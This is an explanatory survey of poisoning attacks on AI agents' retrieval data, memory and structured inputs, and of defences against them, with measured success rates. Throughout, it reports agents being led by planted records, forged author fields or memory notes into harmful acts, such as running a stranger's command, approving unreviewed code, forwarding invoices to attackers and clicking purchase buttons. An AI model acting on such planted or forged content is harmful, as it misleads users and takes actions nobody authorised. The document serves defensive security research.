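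*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that older poisoning attacks are less effective against GraphRAG, which retrieves from a graph of facts extracted from documents. PoisonedRAG succeeded on an average of 79.8% of questions against ordinary retrieval over three collections, but on only 40.1% against GraphRAG with local search and 10.7% with global search. The extraction step finds few facts in texts written to rank well in ordinary retrieval, and those facts form small clusters that rank low because they are weakly connected to the rest of the graph.

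Chen and colleagues' own attack links the false claim to true facts already in the graph, so that the claim appears to be a later development of those facts. This raised the success rate to 72.2% with local search and 31.7% with global search, though on one of the three collections the rate with global search was only about 10%. Building a graph from documents therefore makes poisoning harder but does not prevent it, and an attacker who understands the graph can regain much of the lost success rate.

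In the second kind of graph, software or staff write the records directly, and the agent retrieves them with exact queries rather than similarity scores. The retrieval condition is met if the planted record matches the query. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies a graph of this type with about 42 million nodes, which developers use in production to answer questions about a large body of code. Agents access it through MCP.

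In the main scenario, an agent has to say whether a piece of code is protected against SQL injection. Before the attack, it found no record of the code and correctly answered that it could not confirm any protection. The researchers then added three nodes, one of which described a function that cleans dangerous input. No such function existed. The agent followed the false links and concluded that the risk appeared to be dealt with. (The researchers removed all their planted records afterwards.)

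The researchers then gave the same false data to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through a tool that each model chose to call. The models accepted the data in all 269 valid trials. Six of the 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 included caveats, and if those didn't count as acceptance, that model's rate would be 80%. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and it is unknown whether their successors do better.

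The 100% figure depends on the researchers having asked a direct yes-or-no question. When they instead asked three of the models for a general analysis of the code's security, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. Crude fakes with suspicious names fooled none of three models, fakes with small inconsistencies fooled them 15% to 32% of the time, and competent fakes always succeeded. Models also mostly rejected planted examples of obviously insecure code, because they could judge the code without knowing where it came from. They can't do that with a plausible statement of fact about a system they have never seen.

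GPT-5.1 accepted the false data in every trial when it arrived as the result of a tool call, but in no trial when the researchers pasted it into the conversation as text. Tests that paste documents into a prompt may therefore make some models look safer than they would be as agents.

Altering an existing record worked at least as well as adding new ones. When the researchers changed only the security details attached to a genuine function, three models accepted the change in 97% to 100% of trials, even when they could compare the old and new versions. The shop's altered help page is the same type of attack. The page already ranks first for questions about returns, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything to meet the retrieval condition. The edit also removes the genuine passage that would have contradicted the false one. Most experiments on document retrieval add new texts and leave the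 genuine ones in place, so they may understate what someone with editing rights can do.

### Who can write to the knowledge base

All of these experiments begin with the false text already in the data. Zou and colleagues argue that attackers could put it there, but they inserted it into their own copy of the data. How realistic it is for an attacker to insert false text depends on where the agent gets its information.

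**Public web pages** are the easiest to write, because anyone can publish one and an agent that searches the web has no fixed list of contributors. Getting the page retrieved is harder. A search engine has to index it and rank it well, and search engines have fought manipulation for decades. An attacker has the best chance on an obscure subject with few good competing pages, for the same reason that extra correct passages weakened the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

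**Wikis** let many people make edits, but other editors can undo malicious ones. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That estimate comes from research on training data, which developers often take from periodic copies of the site. If a malicious edit is live when someone makes a copy, it stays in that copy even if Wikipedia's editors revert it an hour later. An agent that reads the live page is exposed for a much shorter time. Company wikis have fewer hostile editors, but often fewer people checking the edits too.

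The risk from **uploads**, such as a customer's complaint or a supplier's PDF, depends on what the company does with the file. If the agent reads the upload only while handling the case it was submitted for, a falsehood in it can affect one decision. If the software adds it to the shared knowledge base, the agent may also use the falsehood as evidence in other people's cases. Companies sometimes do this without much thought, for example by indexing old support tickets so that the agent can learn how staff solved similar problems.

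**Shared drives** usually require an employee's account, which excludes most strangers but not disgruntled staff, contractors or anyone who has stolen a login. The bigger problem may be that anyone who can save a file can also influence what the agent treats as policy, which that permission was never meant to allow. For example, a trainee's draft of the returns policy can sit in the same folder as the approved version, and the retriever may rank the draft first.

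The best concrete evidence of weak access control comes from an **internal database**, the kind of source that should be hardest to write to. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that the tools connecting agents to the 42-million-node graph shared a single database session that did not check each user's permissions, so anyone who could log in to ask a question could also change the records. The researchers judged from the public documentation of four other code-analysis products that similar attacks were feasible to varying degrees, but they did not try them.

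Companies also poison their own knowledge bases by accident. Korn considers outdated documents and conflicting policies the realistic threat for most businesses. An attacker's document is more persuasive, but a forgotten page with last year's refund window can cost the shop money in the same way.

### Planted web pages and AI search

Most public evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the open web. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that a model writes from search results, advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. Nobody had planted the joke to deceive an AI system, but it met both conditions.

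In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately published a false page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. Hardly any other page covered the subject, so the tools had little to check his claim against. This is good evidence that the attack can work quickly and with little effort. However, it is a single demonstration on a trivial subject, and it doesn't show how often the same attack would work on a question that many reliable pages answer.

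Evidence about organised campaigns is harder to interpret. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Later that year, a study by Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate of about 5%. In that study, chatbots cited the network's sites in 8% of answers, which the researchers argued mostly reflected a shortage of reliable pages on the subject, not successful manipulation.

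The two studies used different questions and chatbots, and NewsGuard included leading questions, so neither figure is a general rate. A chatbot may also repeat a claim from its training data without retrieving it. A cited page is better evidence of retrieval, but it doesn't prove that the publisher wrote the page with AI systems in mind.

The harm in all of these cases was a wrong answer on a screen, and no agent went on to issue a refund, change a record or approve code. In their comparison of attack types, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list the poisoning of retrieved documents as demonstrated in the laboratory and the poisoning of an assistant's memory as already found in the wild.

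## Poisoned memory and forged data fields

An agent's memory is a knowledge base that the agent writes itself. Somebody at the shop presumably approved the returns policy, but nobody approves the notes the agent saves after each conversation, and those notes may be based on text from a customer. Once a false note is in the memory, the agent treats it as fact in later conversations.

### How a note is written and read again

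Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two expressions. Let Mₜ be the memory after session t, τₜ the full record of that session, and xₜ the user's request at its start:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

U stands for writing, which happens when a session ends. Some systems store the whole session, some have a model pick out facts, and some link the notes in a graph. ρ stands for retrieval, which selects cₜ, the notes relevant to the new request.

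The session record τₜ contains the user's words and everything the tools returned, including emails, reviews and web pages. Summarizing it can easily obscure who said what. For example, "The customer says a manager waived the photo check for her" may become "Photo check waived for this customer".

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, set three conditions for a successful attack. The system has to write the false memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The last two are the retrieval and generation conditions that a planted document has to meet. The first is new, because the attacker usually can't write to the memory directly and has to get the agent to do it.

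Attackers often poison an agent's memory by hiding a command in a document, telling the agent to remember something about the user. The command is prompt injection, but it leaves behind an ordinary false statement, such as a preference the user never expressed. By the next session the command is gone, so a scan for commands finds nothing.

One poisoned memory entry can cause harm repeatedly. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents the user's wishes so that the agent forwards an invoice to a stranger. An agent without memory would leak only that invoice, but one with memory may save the false preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context.

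### AgentPoison and MINJA

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) was the first demonstration of memory poisoning on agents. It assumes a well-placed attacker who can insert a few records directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base, has a copy of the model that computes the embeddings, and can get a short trigger phrase into the user's request. Software tunes the phrase so that any request containing it lands in its own region of the embedding space, close to the planted records and far from the genuine ones. When a request doesn't contain the phrase, the agent retrieves genuine records and behaves normally.

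The targets were a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for hospital records. On average, the agents retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests, and 62.6% of tests ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. The abstract's success rate of more than 80% matches the retrieval figure. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%.

The 62.6% figure probably includes some harm that the attack did not cause in the intended way. With Llama 3 answering questions, planted records filled the retrieved places in 58.4% of tests and produced the target action in 22.5% of those, or about 13% of all tests. The end-to-end rate was 72.3%, and partly poisoned retrievals or the model's ordinary mistakes may explain much of the difference.

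The hospital agent started with only four records in its memory. Almost every attack the researchers tried, including older ones, worked well on a memory that small, so they added 700 records to make the test harder.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions and read its answers. The attacker words the questions so that the agent reasons as though patient A's data were filed under patient B. The agent saves this reasoning as an example for future use. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves the example, follows it and looks up patient B.

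MINJA still requires a memory that several users share, but sharing can be useful. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which applies the same method to a hospital-records agent, points out that one staff member's questions help the agent answer another's.

In tests on agents built with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Dong and colleagues got the agents to produce the false reasoning for their memory in 98.2% of attempts. The agents then repeated that reasoning for 76.8% of later questions about the victim. This second rate was lowest, 57.0%, when the aim was to make the agent mix up two patients, and highest, 98.9%, when it was to steer a GPT-4o shopping agent to a different product.

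These memories were also nearly empty, with at most four records at the start and 30 to 50 ordinary queries mixed in with the attacker's. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate at mixing up patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% in the tests on medication and shopping.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) calls both sets of assumptions impractical, because an attacker would need the user's credentials to reach a personal assistant or its memory. This objection is fair for an assistant that serves one person, but weaker for the shop's agent, which talks to anybody. If that agent kept one set of notes for all customers, an attacker could use MINJA as an ordinary customer, without another user's credentials.

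### Tests on agents in 2026

Torres and colleagues had their attacker send an email to a user whose office assistant reads the inbox by itself and saves what it finds there. In one example, the email says that a colleague has a new email address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The email doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a command, and its claim is plausible because colleagues do sometimes change their addresses.

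Across five agent designs and four models, the assistant stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and the content influenced a later task about 60% of the time. The high storage rate is unsurprising because, according to Torres and colleagues, agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately on six models from the first half of 2026. In their tests, the attacker controlled a document, web page or email that the user asked the assistant to read. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5%.

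Once the false memory was in the store, most of that difference disappeared. For requests on a related subject, the system retrieved the memory 96% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 94% with Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 acted on a retrieved memory 79% of the time, and Sonnet 60%. Sonnet was far better at refusing to write the memory than at ignoring one it already had. The full attack succeeded on related agent tasks between 3.0% and 66.0% of the time, depending on the model, and on unrelated tasks at most 5.0% of the time.

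Part of the difference between models comes from the software around them. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Sonnet 4.6 stayed fairly resistant to the memories that change an agent's actions, even in more permissive setups, so its training probably helps too.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that succeeded in the earlier tests, so these are not general success rates, but they show that the weakness exists in products people use.

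*MemoryDojo* tracks a poisoned tool result through later sessions and compares five open-source memory systems. The researchers planted the text only in the first session, then let an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The planted text is an instruction, so a copy stored intact counts as prompt injection.

In 93 sequences of tasks from a single area, four of the systems stored some form of the poison in nearly every run. The exception was Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session and stored the poison in 61% of runs. The systems differed more in how often the agent retrieved the poison and acted on it. With Graphiti, the agent retrieved it in 33% of later tasks and acted on it in 8%. With A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, the agent retrieved it in 90% and acted on it in 21%. When the researchers tuned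 the poisoned text to each memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted more often, in 9% to 46% of later tasks depending on the system.

When an agent acts on a poisoned note, the record of that session also contains the poison and can produce a second poisoned note. With tuned text and A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these copies, and 13% retrieved only copies. Deleting the original note may therefore not stop the attack.

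All of these sequences started with an empty memory. In another test, the researchers first loaded about 50 sessions of harmless conversation and then ran tasks from several areas. The agent acted on the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks. It never did so with Letta, which had been the worst system in the single-area runs with tuned text. Mixing the areas lowers the rates even without the harmless history, but every system also did better with that history than without it. The extra notes compete with the poison for retrieval, much as extra correct passages did in Zhang and colleagues' tests on documents.

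A low rate per task can still mean that many users are affected. With the Memora system, 5.3% of later tasks went wrong, but 45% of the sequences contained at least one such task. A new assistant is easier to poison than one with months of notes. For both, the risk is much higher over a year of use than in any one session.

In *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory, an agent with the MilaMem system followed the poisoned memory in 60% of 360 attacks. When a language model screened the notes both before storage and after retrieval, the rate fell to 11.39%. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters applied when memories are written were much less effective against less direct attacks that spread the harm over several entries or lie dormant until a particular context arises. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly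 cover memory poisoning.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary marketers have used this attack outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products. The businesses spanned more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

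Most of the prompts were attached to "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

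The request arrives as the user's own message because the user clicked the link. Training a model to rank the user's text above web page text therefore offers little protection. It is also reasonable for the assistant to obey, since people do ask assistants to remember things.

Microsoft counted attempts, however, and did not establish how many assistants saved the recommendation or how many people received worse advice because of it. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. The effect also varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The findings are good evidence that legitimate companies consider the method worth trying and that it costs them almost nothing, but much weaker evidence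 that it works.

### Text that looks like trusted data

A poisoned note misleads the agent about some fact, such as a customer's rights or a colleague's address. Text can also mislead the agent about where the text came from, a deception that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

Suppose the shop stores each complaint as a record with several fields. The shop's software fills in the sender's name and the date, and the customer writes only the message. A dishonest customer words the message so that part of it looks like a separate record, in which the shop's manager approves the refund. The database contains only the customer's record, but the model may respond as if there were two and issue the refund because the manager appears to have approved it.

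Choi and colleagues divide the agent's data into two parts:

D = (D_T, D_U)

D_T is trusted data, which the tools or the agent generate by their own logic. It includes an email's sender address, a comment's author name, and the record of the agent's earlier tool calls. D_U is untrusted data, which outsiders can control, such as the email's body or the comment's text. I stands for the instructions from the developer and the user, and D_A for the attacker's text. The sign ‖ means that the text after it is embedded in what comes before it.

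In both kinds of attack, the attacker can place D_A only in the untrusted part. An instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The model's output is then almost the same as if the attacker had written part of the instructions. An agent data injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Here the output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had been part of the trusted data. The instructions are unchanged, so the agent continues with the user's task but relies on a forged name, number or record. Choi and colleagues classify both attacks as indirect prompt injection because both enter through content the agent reads. But most defences against prompt injection aim to keep the attacker's text out of the instructions, and doing so does not keep it out of the trusted data.

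### Why a model accepts a forged boundary

Programs exchange records in formats such as JSON, which use punctuation marks to show where each field begins and ends. A program called a parser reads these records by following exact rules. If a customer types one of those punctuation marks in a message, the shop's software labels it as ordinary text, so the parser doesn't treat it as a boundary. An attacker can fool the parser only with an exactly correct boundary, which the labelling prevents.

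A model does not apply such rules, so text that resembles a boundary can act as one, even when the software has correctly labelled it as ordinary text. In tests on GPT-5.2, Choi and colleagues replaced the usual marks with others, some of which looked nothing like the originals, and the attack still succeeded on 36% to 43% of JSON cases. Fakes that did not form a complete record worked much less often, which is consistent with the model responding to overall resemblance.

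Filtering out one or two marks isn't enough, because many others also work. Choi and colleagues tested a filter that removed a wide range of marks from untrusted fields, and the success rate of attacks on JSON fell to between 0.0% and 3.0%. But web addresses and file names contain the same marks, so the filter also reduced the models' accuracy on harmless JSON questions from more than 81% to about 70%.

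### Six models and eight products

Choi and colleagues asked six models simple questions about records, such as who wrote the first comment. On JSON data, the attacks' success rates ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. On web-page data, which lists a page's buttons and text with an identifier for each item, they ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The models date from the second half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

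The researchers then attacked real products that can browse the web for a user. The attack could make Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click a button of the attacker's choice, such as one that buys a product, while they were summarising customer reviews. It failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because Atlas gives the items on a page random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

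Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran a stranger's command because a forged author name made it appear to come from the project's maintainer. They also accepted a malicious code change without reading it, because a forged record indicated that they had already reviewed it and found it harmless. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude misidentified the sender of a message.

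The coding agents and Claude in Chrome asked for the user's approval before acting, but this gave little protection. The coding agents explained the action with the same false attribution that had misled them, and Claude in Chrome did not say which button it was about to click. The attacker needs to know how a product arranges its data, but the researchers found this out for every product they attacked.

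### Defences and the vendors' replies

Choi and colleagues also tested defences with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, the standard set of agent tasks. They used 96 ordinary tasks and 108 data injections, and ran AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections for comparison.

| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for commands | 50.0% |
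| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps outside text away from the model that picks the tools | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from and applies policies | 23.1% |
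| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on each value | 0.0% |

Instruction injections succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time across these setups, including 0.2% with no added defence. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contained no commands for it to find. AlignmentCheck had difficulty with data injections because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, which made most of its actions look appropriate.

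The contrast between 50.0% and 0.7% exaggerates how much stronger data injection is. The instruction injections are a fixed set from a benchmark published in 2024, and developers have had time to train against such attacks. Adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues would probably succeed far more often. Still, Choi and colleagues' comparison shows that a defence can perform almost perfectly on a standard injection test yet miss about half of the data injections.

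Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every data injection, but it completed just 36.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Progent and the random codes gave partial protection and reduced task completion only slightly, to 81.4% and 83.3%. The random codes work when the attacker has to imitate a particular field, because he can't guess its code, but they fail when he adds a false entry to a list that the agent processes as a whole, such as a payment in a list of transactions it is adding up. The normal version of CaMeL might do better than its 23.1%, since the researchers found a bug that kept it from correctly tracking which values were untrusted.

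Choi and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied by the time the paper appeared in July 2026.

### Falsified tool descriptions

Tools that an agent reaches through MCP come with descriptions written by their providers, and the model uses these to decide which tool to call and how. An attacker who provides a tool can therefore place a falsified description where the agent expects reliable information, without having to forge a boundary. *MCPTox*, a 2025 benchmark, tests this attack on tools from real MCP servers. The description may misstate what the tool does or contain a command to the model, so the attack can be data poisoning, prompt injection or both.

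## Detecting and containing poisoned data

A false refund window gives an injection scanner nothing to find, and nothing else on the page shows what the number should be.

Attackers write fluent text that fits in with the rest of a knowledge base, but many defences look for text that stands out. Xu and colleagues call this a signal mismatch. Defences also tend to come late in the process. Of the 56 defence papers in the survey, only four describe defences that act mainly on the knowledge base, although most of the attack papers describe attacks that start there. Only two of the 56 cover attacks that target more than a fixed list of questions, and both protect private data, not the accuracy of answers.

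To catch a plausible falsehood, a defender needs information from outside the document, such as who wrote it, what other documents say, or which answer later turned out to be wrong.

### Who can write, and who did

The first defence is to keep false text out. The shop could let only its policy team edit the returns pages, require a second person to approve each change, and store customers' uploads in a separate collection that the agent never searches for policy. None of these rules requires anyone to recognise false text. They also limit how many documents one attacker can plant, and most of the later defences work only if that number is small.

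Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and who could change it. The storage software has to create this record itself, because an attacker can type any author or date into a document's text. Xu and colleagues describe two such systems. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie an answer to its supporting evidence.

Verifying where data came from doesn't establish that it is true. If an employee with editing rights changes a refund window from 60 to 600, the record is still valid, though it does show that the number changed on Tuesday and who changed it. Another system in the survey, RAGShield, checks numerical claims across sources and over time. A check like that could flag the tenfold jump for a person to review, even though the new sentence looks ordinary.

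There is little direct evidence on how much write control helps, because most experiments begin with the planted text already in place. The indirect evidence is that the later defences weaken in tests as the number of planted texts grows.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

A filter can discard suspicious passages after the retriever has picked them. Many filters use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Strings of tuned characters have high perplexity, but fluent falsehoods usually don't.

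In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against nine attacks. They set the threshold at the highest score among 1,000 genuine texts so that the filter would raise almost no false alarms. On the Natural Questions collection, it missed nearly all the planted texts from every attack. On the HotpotQA collection, it caught nearly all the texts from three attacks but missed every text from the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, the standard five-text attack.

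Lowering the perplexity threshold would not help much. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang and colleagues found that the texts they planted had an average perplexity of 55 on Natural Questions, compared with 32 for genuine ones. The two ranges overlapped so heavily that any threshold would miss many planted texts or block many genuine ones.

Other filters compare the retrieved passages with each other. TrustRAG groups them by embedding similarity, because texts written to push the same false answer tend to be alike. It then has the model weigh the remaining passages against its own knowledge. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that TrustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's average success rate on HotpotQA from 90% to 2.3%. However, PoisonedRAG predates TrustRAG, so PoisonedRAG's designers had no reason to make their texts differ from one another.

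### One vote per passage

Normally the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one persuasive false passage can lead it to distrust the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer drawn from that passage.

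Suppose the retriever returns ten passages about damaged blenders. Seven genuine ones give the refund window as 60 days, and three planted ones give it as 600. The vote is 7 to 3 for 60 days, so the customer gets the right answer. With six planted passages, the vote is 6 to 4 for 600 days, and the system gives the wrong answer just as reliably. If the retriever returns only five passages and all five are planted, no way of counting votes can recover the right answer, because no genuine passage was retrieved.

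The method comes with a guarantee. Let k′ be the number of planted passages, v₁ the number of genuine passages that support the leading answer, and v₂ the number that support the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > k′

Each planted passage has one vote, so the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, which is too few to close the gap. This proof holds whatever the planted text contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

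In the first example, v₁ − v₂ is 7 − 0, which is greater than 3. But suppose that only four of the seven genuine passages say 60 days, two don't mention damaged goods, and one is an old page that says 30. The margin is now 4 − 1 = 3, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker can force a 4–4 tie by making all three planted passages repeat the old figure. Outdated pages therefore make a knowledge base easier to attack.

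Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free text is harder because answers can mean the same thing in different words, such as "60 days" and "two months". RobustRAG can extract the keywords from each answer, count how many answers contain each one, and have the model write a final answer using only the keywords that appear in enough answers. For longer answers, it can add up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when given each passage separately.

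Xiang and colleagues tested the RobustRAG defence on 100 questions from each of several collections, with ten Google Search passages per question. With Llama 2 answering multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 78% without an attack. For 69% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a single planted passage contained. For short free-text answers, the provable share was only 26% to 38%, depending on the model, the collection and the method of combining answers. These figures are for the worst case, and in actual attacks with one planted passage, the system gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, compared with more than 90% in some tests without the defence. With five planted passages out of ten, the provable share fell to zero.

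Developers calculate the certificate in advance, using clean passages and a known correct answer. It therefore describes how well a system holds up on a set of test questions, and the shop can't use it to check whether today's reply to a customer is safe.

The guarantee also requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. It is less reasonable for the shop, which probably has only one page on returns. An attacker could outnumber that page by planting two others, or edit it and leave no genuine page on the subject.

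Tracking provenance could help. If the system records who wrote each passage, it can count one vote per contributor instead of one per passage, so a single supplier with six uploads can't outvote the policy team. An attacker with several accounts could still get around this.

Voting is also slower than ordinary retrieval. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long in tests by its developers, Xiang and colleagues, and about 7.5 times as long in tests by Yang and colleagues. Voting is also poorly suited to questions that no single passage can answer. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for future work, and later tests suggest that the problem is serious. With one planted passage in ten, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 3% to 18% of the time on two collections of mostly simple questions, but 19% to 40% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions are designed to require more than one passage.

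### RAGSentinel and its certificate

Those later tests come from *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a certified filter that lets the model read several passages together. The filter uses a second, separately chosen model, the surrogate encoder, to turn text into lists of numbers.

The encoder processes the customer's question alone, then with each retrieved passage in turn. The difference between the two results is the passage's "shift", which reflects how that passage changes the encoder's internal state. All the passages are about blenders and refunds, so their shifts partly overlap. RAGSentinel removes this common part by subtracting the average shift.

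Ideally, the remaining shifts point in similar directions for passages that agree and in a different direction for a passage that makes a different claim. RAGSentinel estimates the majority's position with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. One extreme value can move an ordinary average a long way, but the geometric median stays near the majority as long as planted passages are a minority. The filter then scores each passage by its distance from this point and from its nearest neighbours, drops the outliers, and passes on at most half of the passages (rounded up).

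Quan and colleagues prove that the passages it keeps will include no planted ones if certain conditions hold:

- Planted passages make up less than half of those retrieved.
- The genuine passages' shifts lie close together and don't cancel out when the filter subtracts the average.
- Every planted passage's shift is far enough from every genuine one, by a margin that the theorem specifies.

The last condition makes this certificate weaker than RobustRAG's. Voting limits the influence of a planted passage whatever it contains, but RAGSentinel's proof covers only falsehoods that look different once encoded. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents may not meet this condition. The shop also can't check the condition for a live question, because it doesn't know which passages are planted.

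The researchers also assume that the attacker has no access to the encoder. That may be hard to ensure, since anyone can download the default encoder. They tested attacks designed with full knowledge of the method but without access to the encoder's output, and these raised the success rate on HotpotQA only from 8% to at most 11%. They list defending against an attacker who can query the encoder as an open problem.

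In tests, RAGSentinel worked well when few passages were planted. With one planted passage in ten, none of the three types of attack succeeded more than 11% of the time on any of the three collections or three small open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 38% of the time with no defence, 6% with RobustRAG and 3% with RAGSentinel. RAGSentinel took about one second per question, compared with half a second for ordinary retrieval and three seconds for RobustRAG.

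However, RAGSentinel also discards genuine passages. When there was no attack, accuracy fell by 0 to 15 percentage points, with the largest drop for Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA (from 76% to 61%). A business whose data is poisoned once a year might lose more from the extra mistakes than from the attack.

With two planted passages in ten, the attack success rate stayed below 14%. With four or more, wrong answers outnumbered right ones. Four in ten is still a minority, so the first condition held, and one of the others must have failed on many questions. A company can therefore still be vulnerable when most of its documents are genuine.

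### Tracing the source of a wrong answer

Filters and votes have to work without access to the right answer. Once a customer or employee has reported an error, though, the defender knows the question, the wrong answer, and that some document probably caused it.

RAGOrigin, the system that Zhang and colleagues present in *Who Taught the Lie?*, uses this information in three steps. It first ranks the whole knowledge base by similarity to the question and works down the list in batches the size of a normal retrieval. The model answers the question again using each batch, and the search stops once half of the batches tried have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. With batches of five, the search stops at ten texts if the first batch produces "600 days" and the second doesn't, but it covers at least 20 if both do. The wider search catches planted texts that narrowly missed the original top five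 and would move up once someone deleted the others.

RAGOrigin then gives each text u a responsibility score:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the similarity between the text's embedding and the question's. SC measures how well a language model can predict the question after reading the text, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts all three scores on a common scale and averages them. A clustering program then splits the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and RAGOrigin labels the high-scoring group as poisoned.

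RAGOrigin does not need the planted text to look suspicious. In the main tests, with nine attacks on five collections, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Tracing one error took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

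An earlier tracing method, RAGForensics, asks a language model to judge whether each text is responsible for a bad output. It did well against texts that only stated falsehoods, but it missed 79% of the texts planted by the Phantom attack on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. The Phantom texts also contain instructions, which misled the model. An investigator who uses a language model to examine poisoned documents therefore has to protect that model from prompt injection too.

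RAGOrigin depends on somebody noticing the error and reporting it honestly, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to do that. Its clustering step also always produces a high-scoring group, even if the model made a mistake without any poisoned data. Someone has to confirm separately that poisoning caused the error before deleting the flagged texts.

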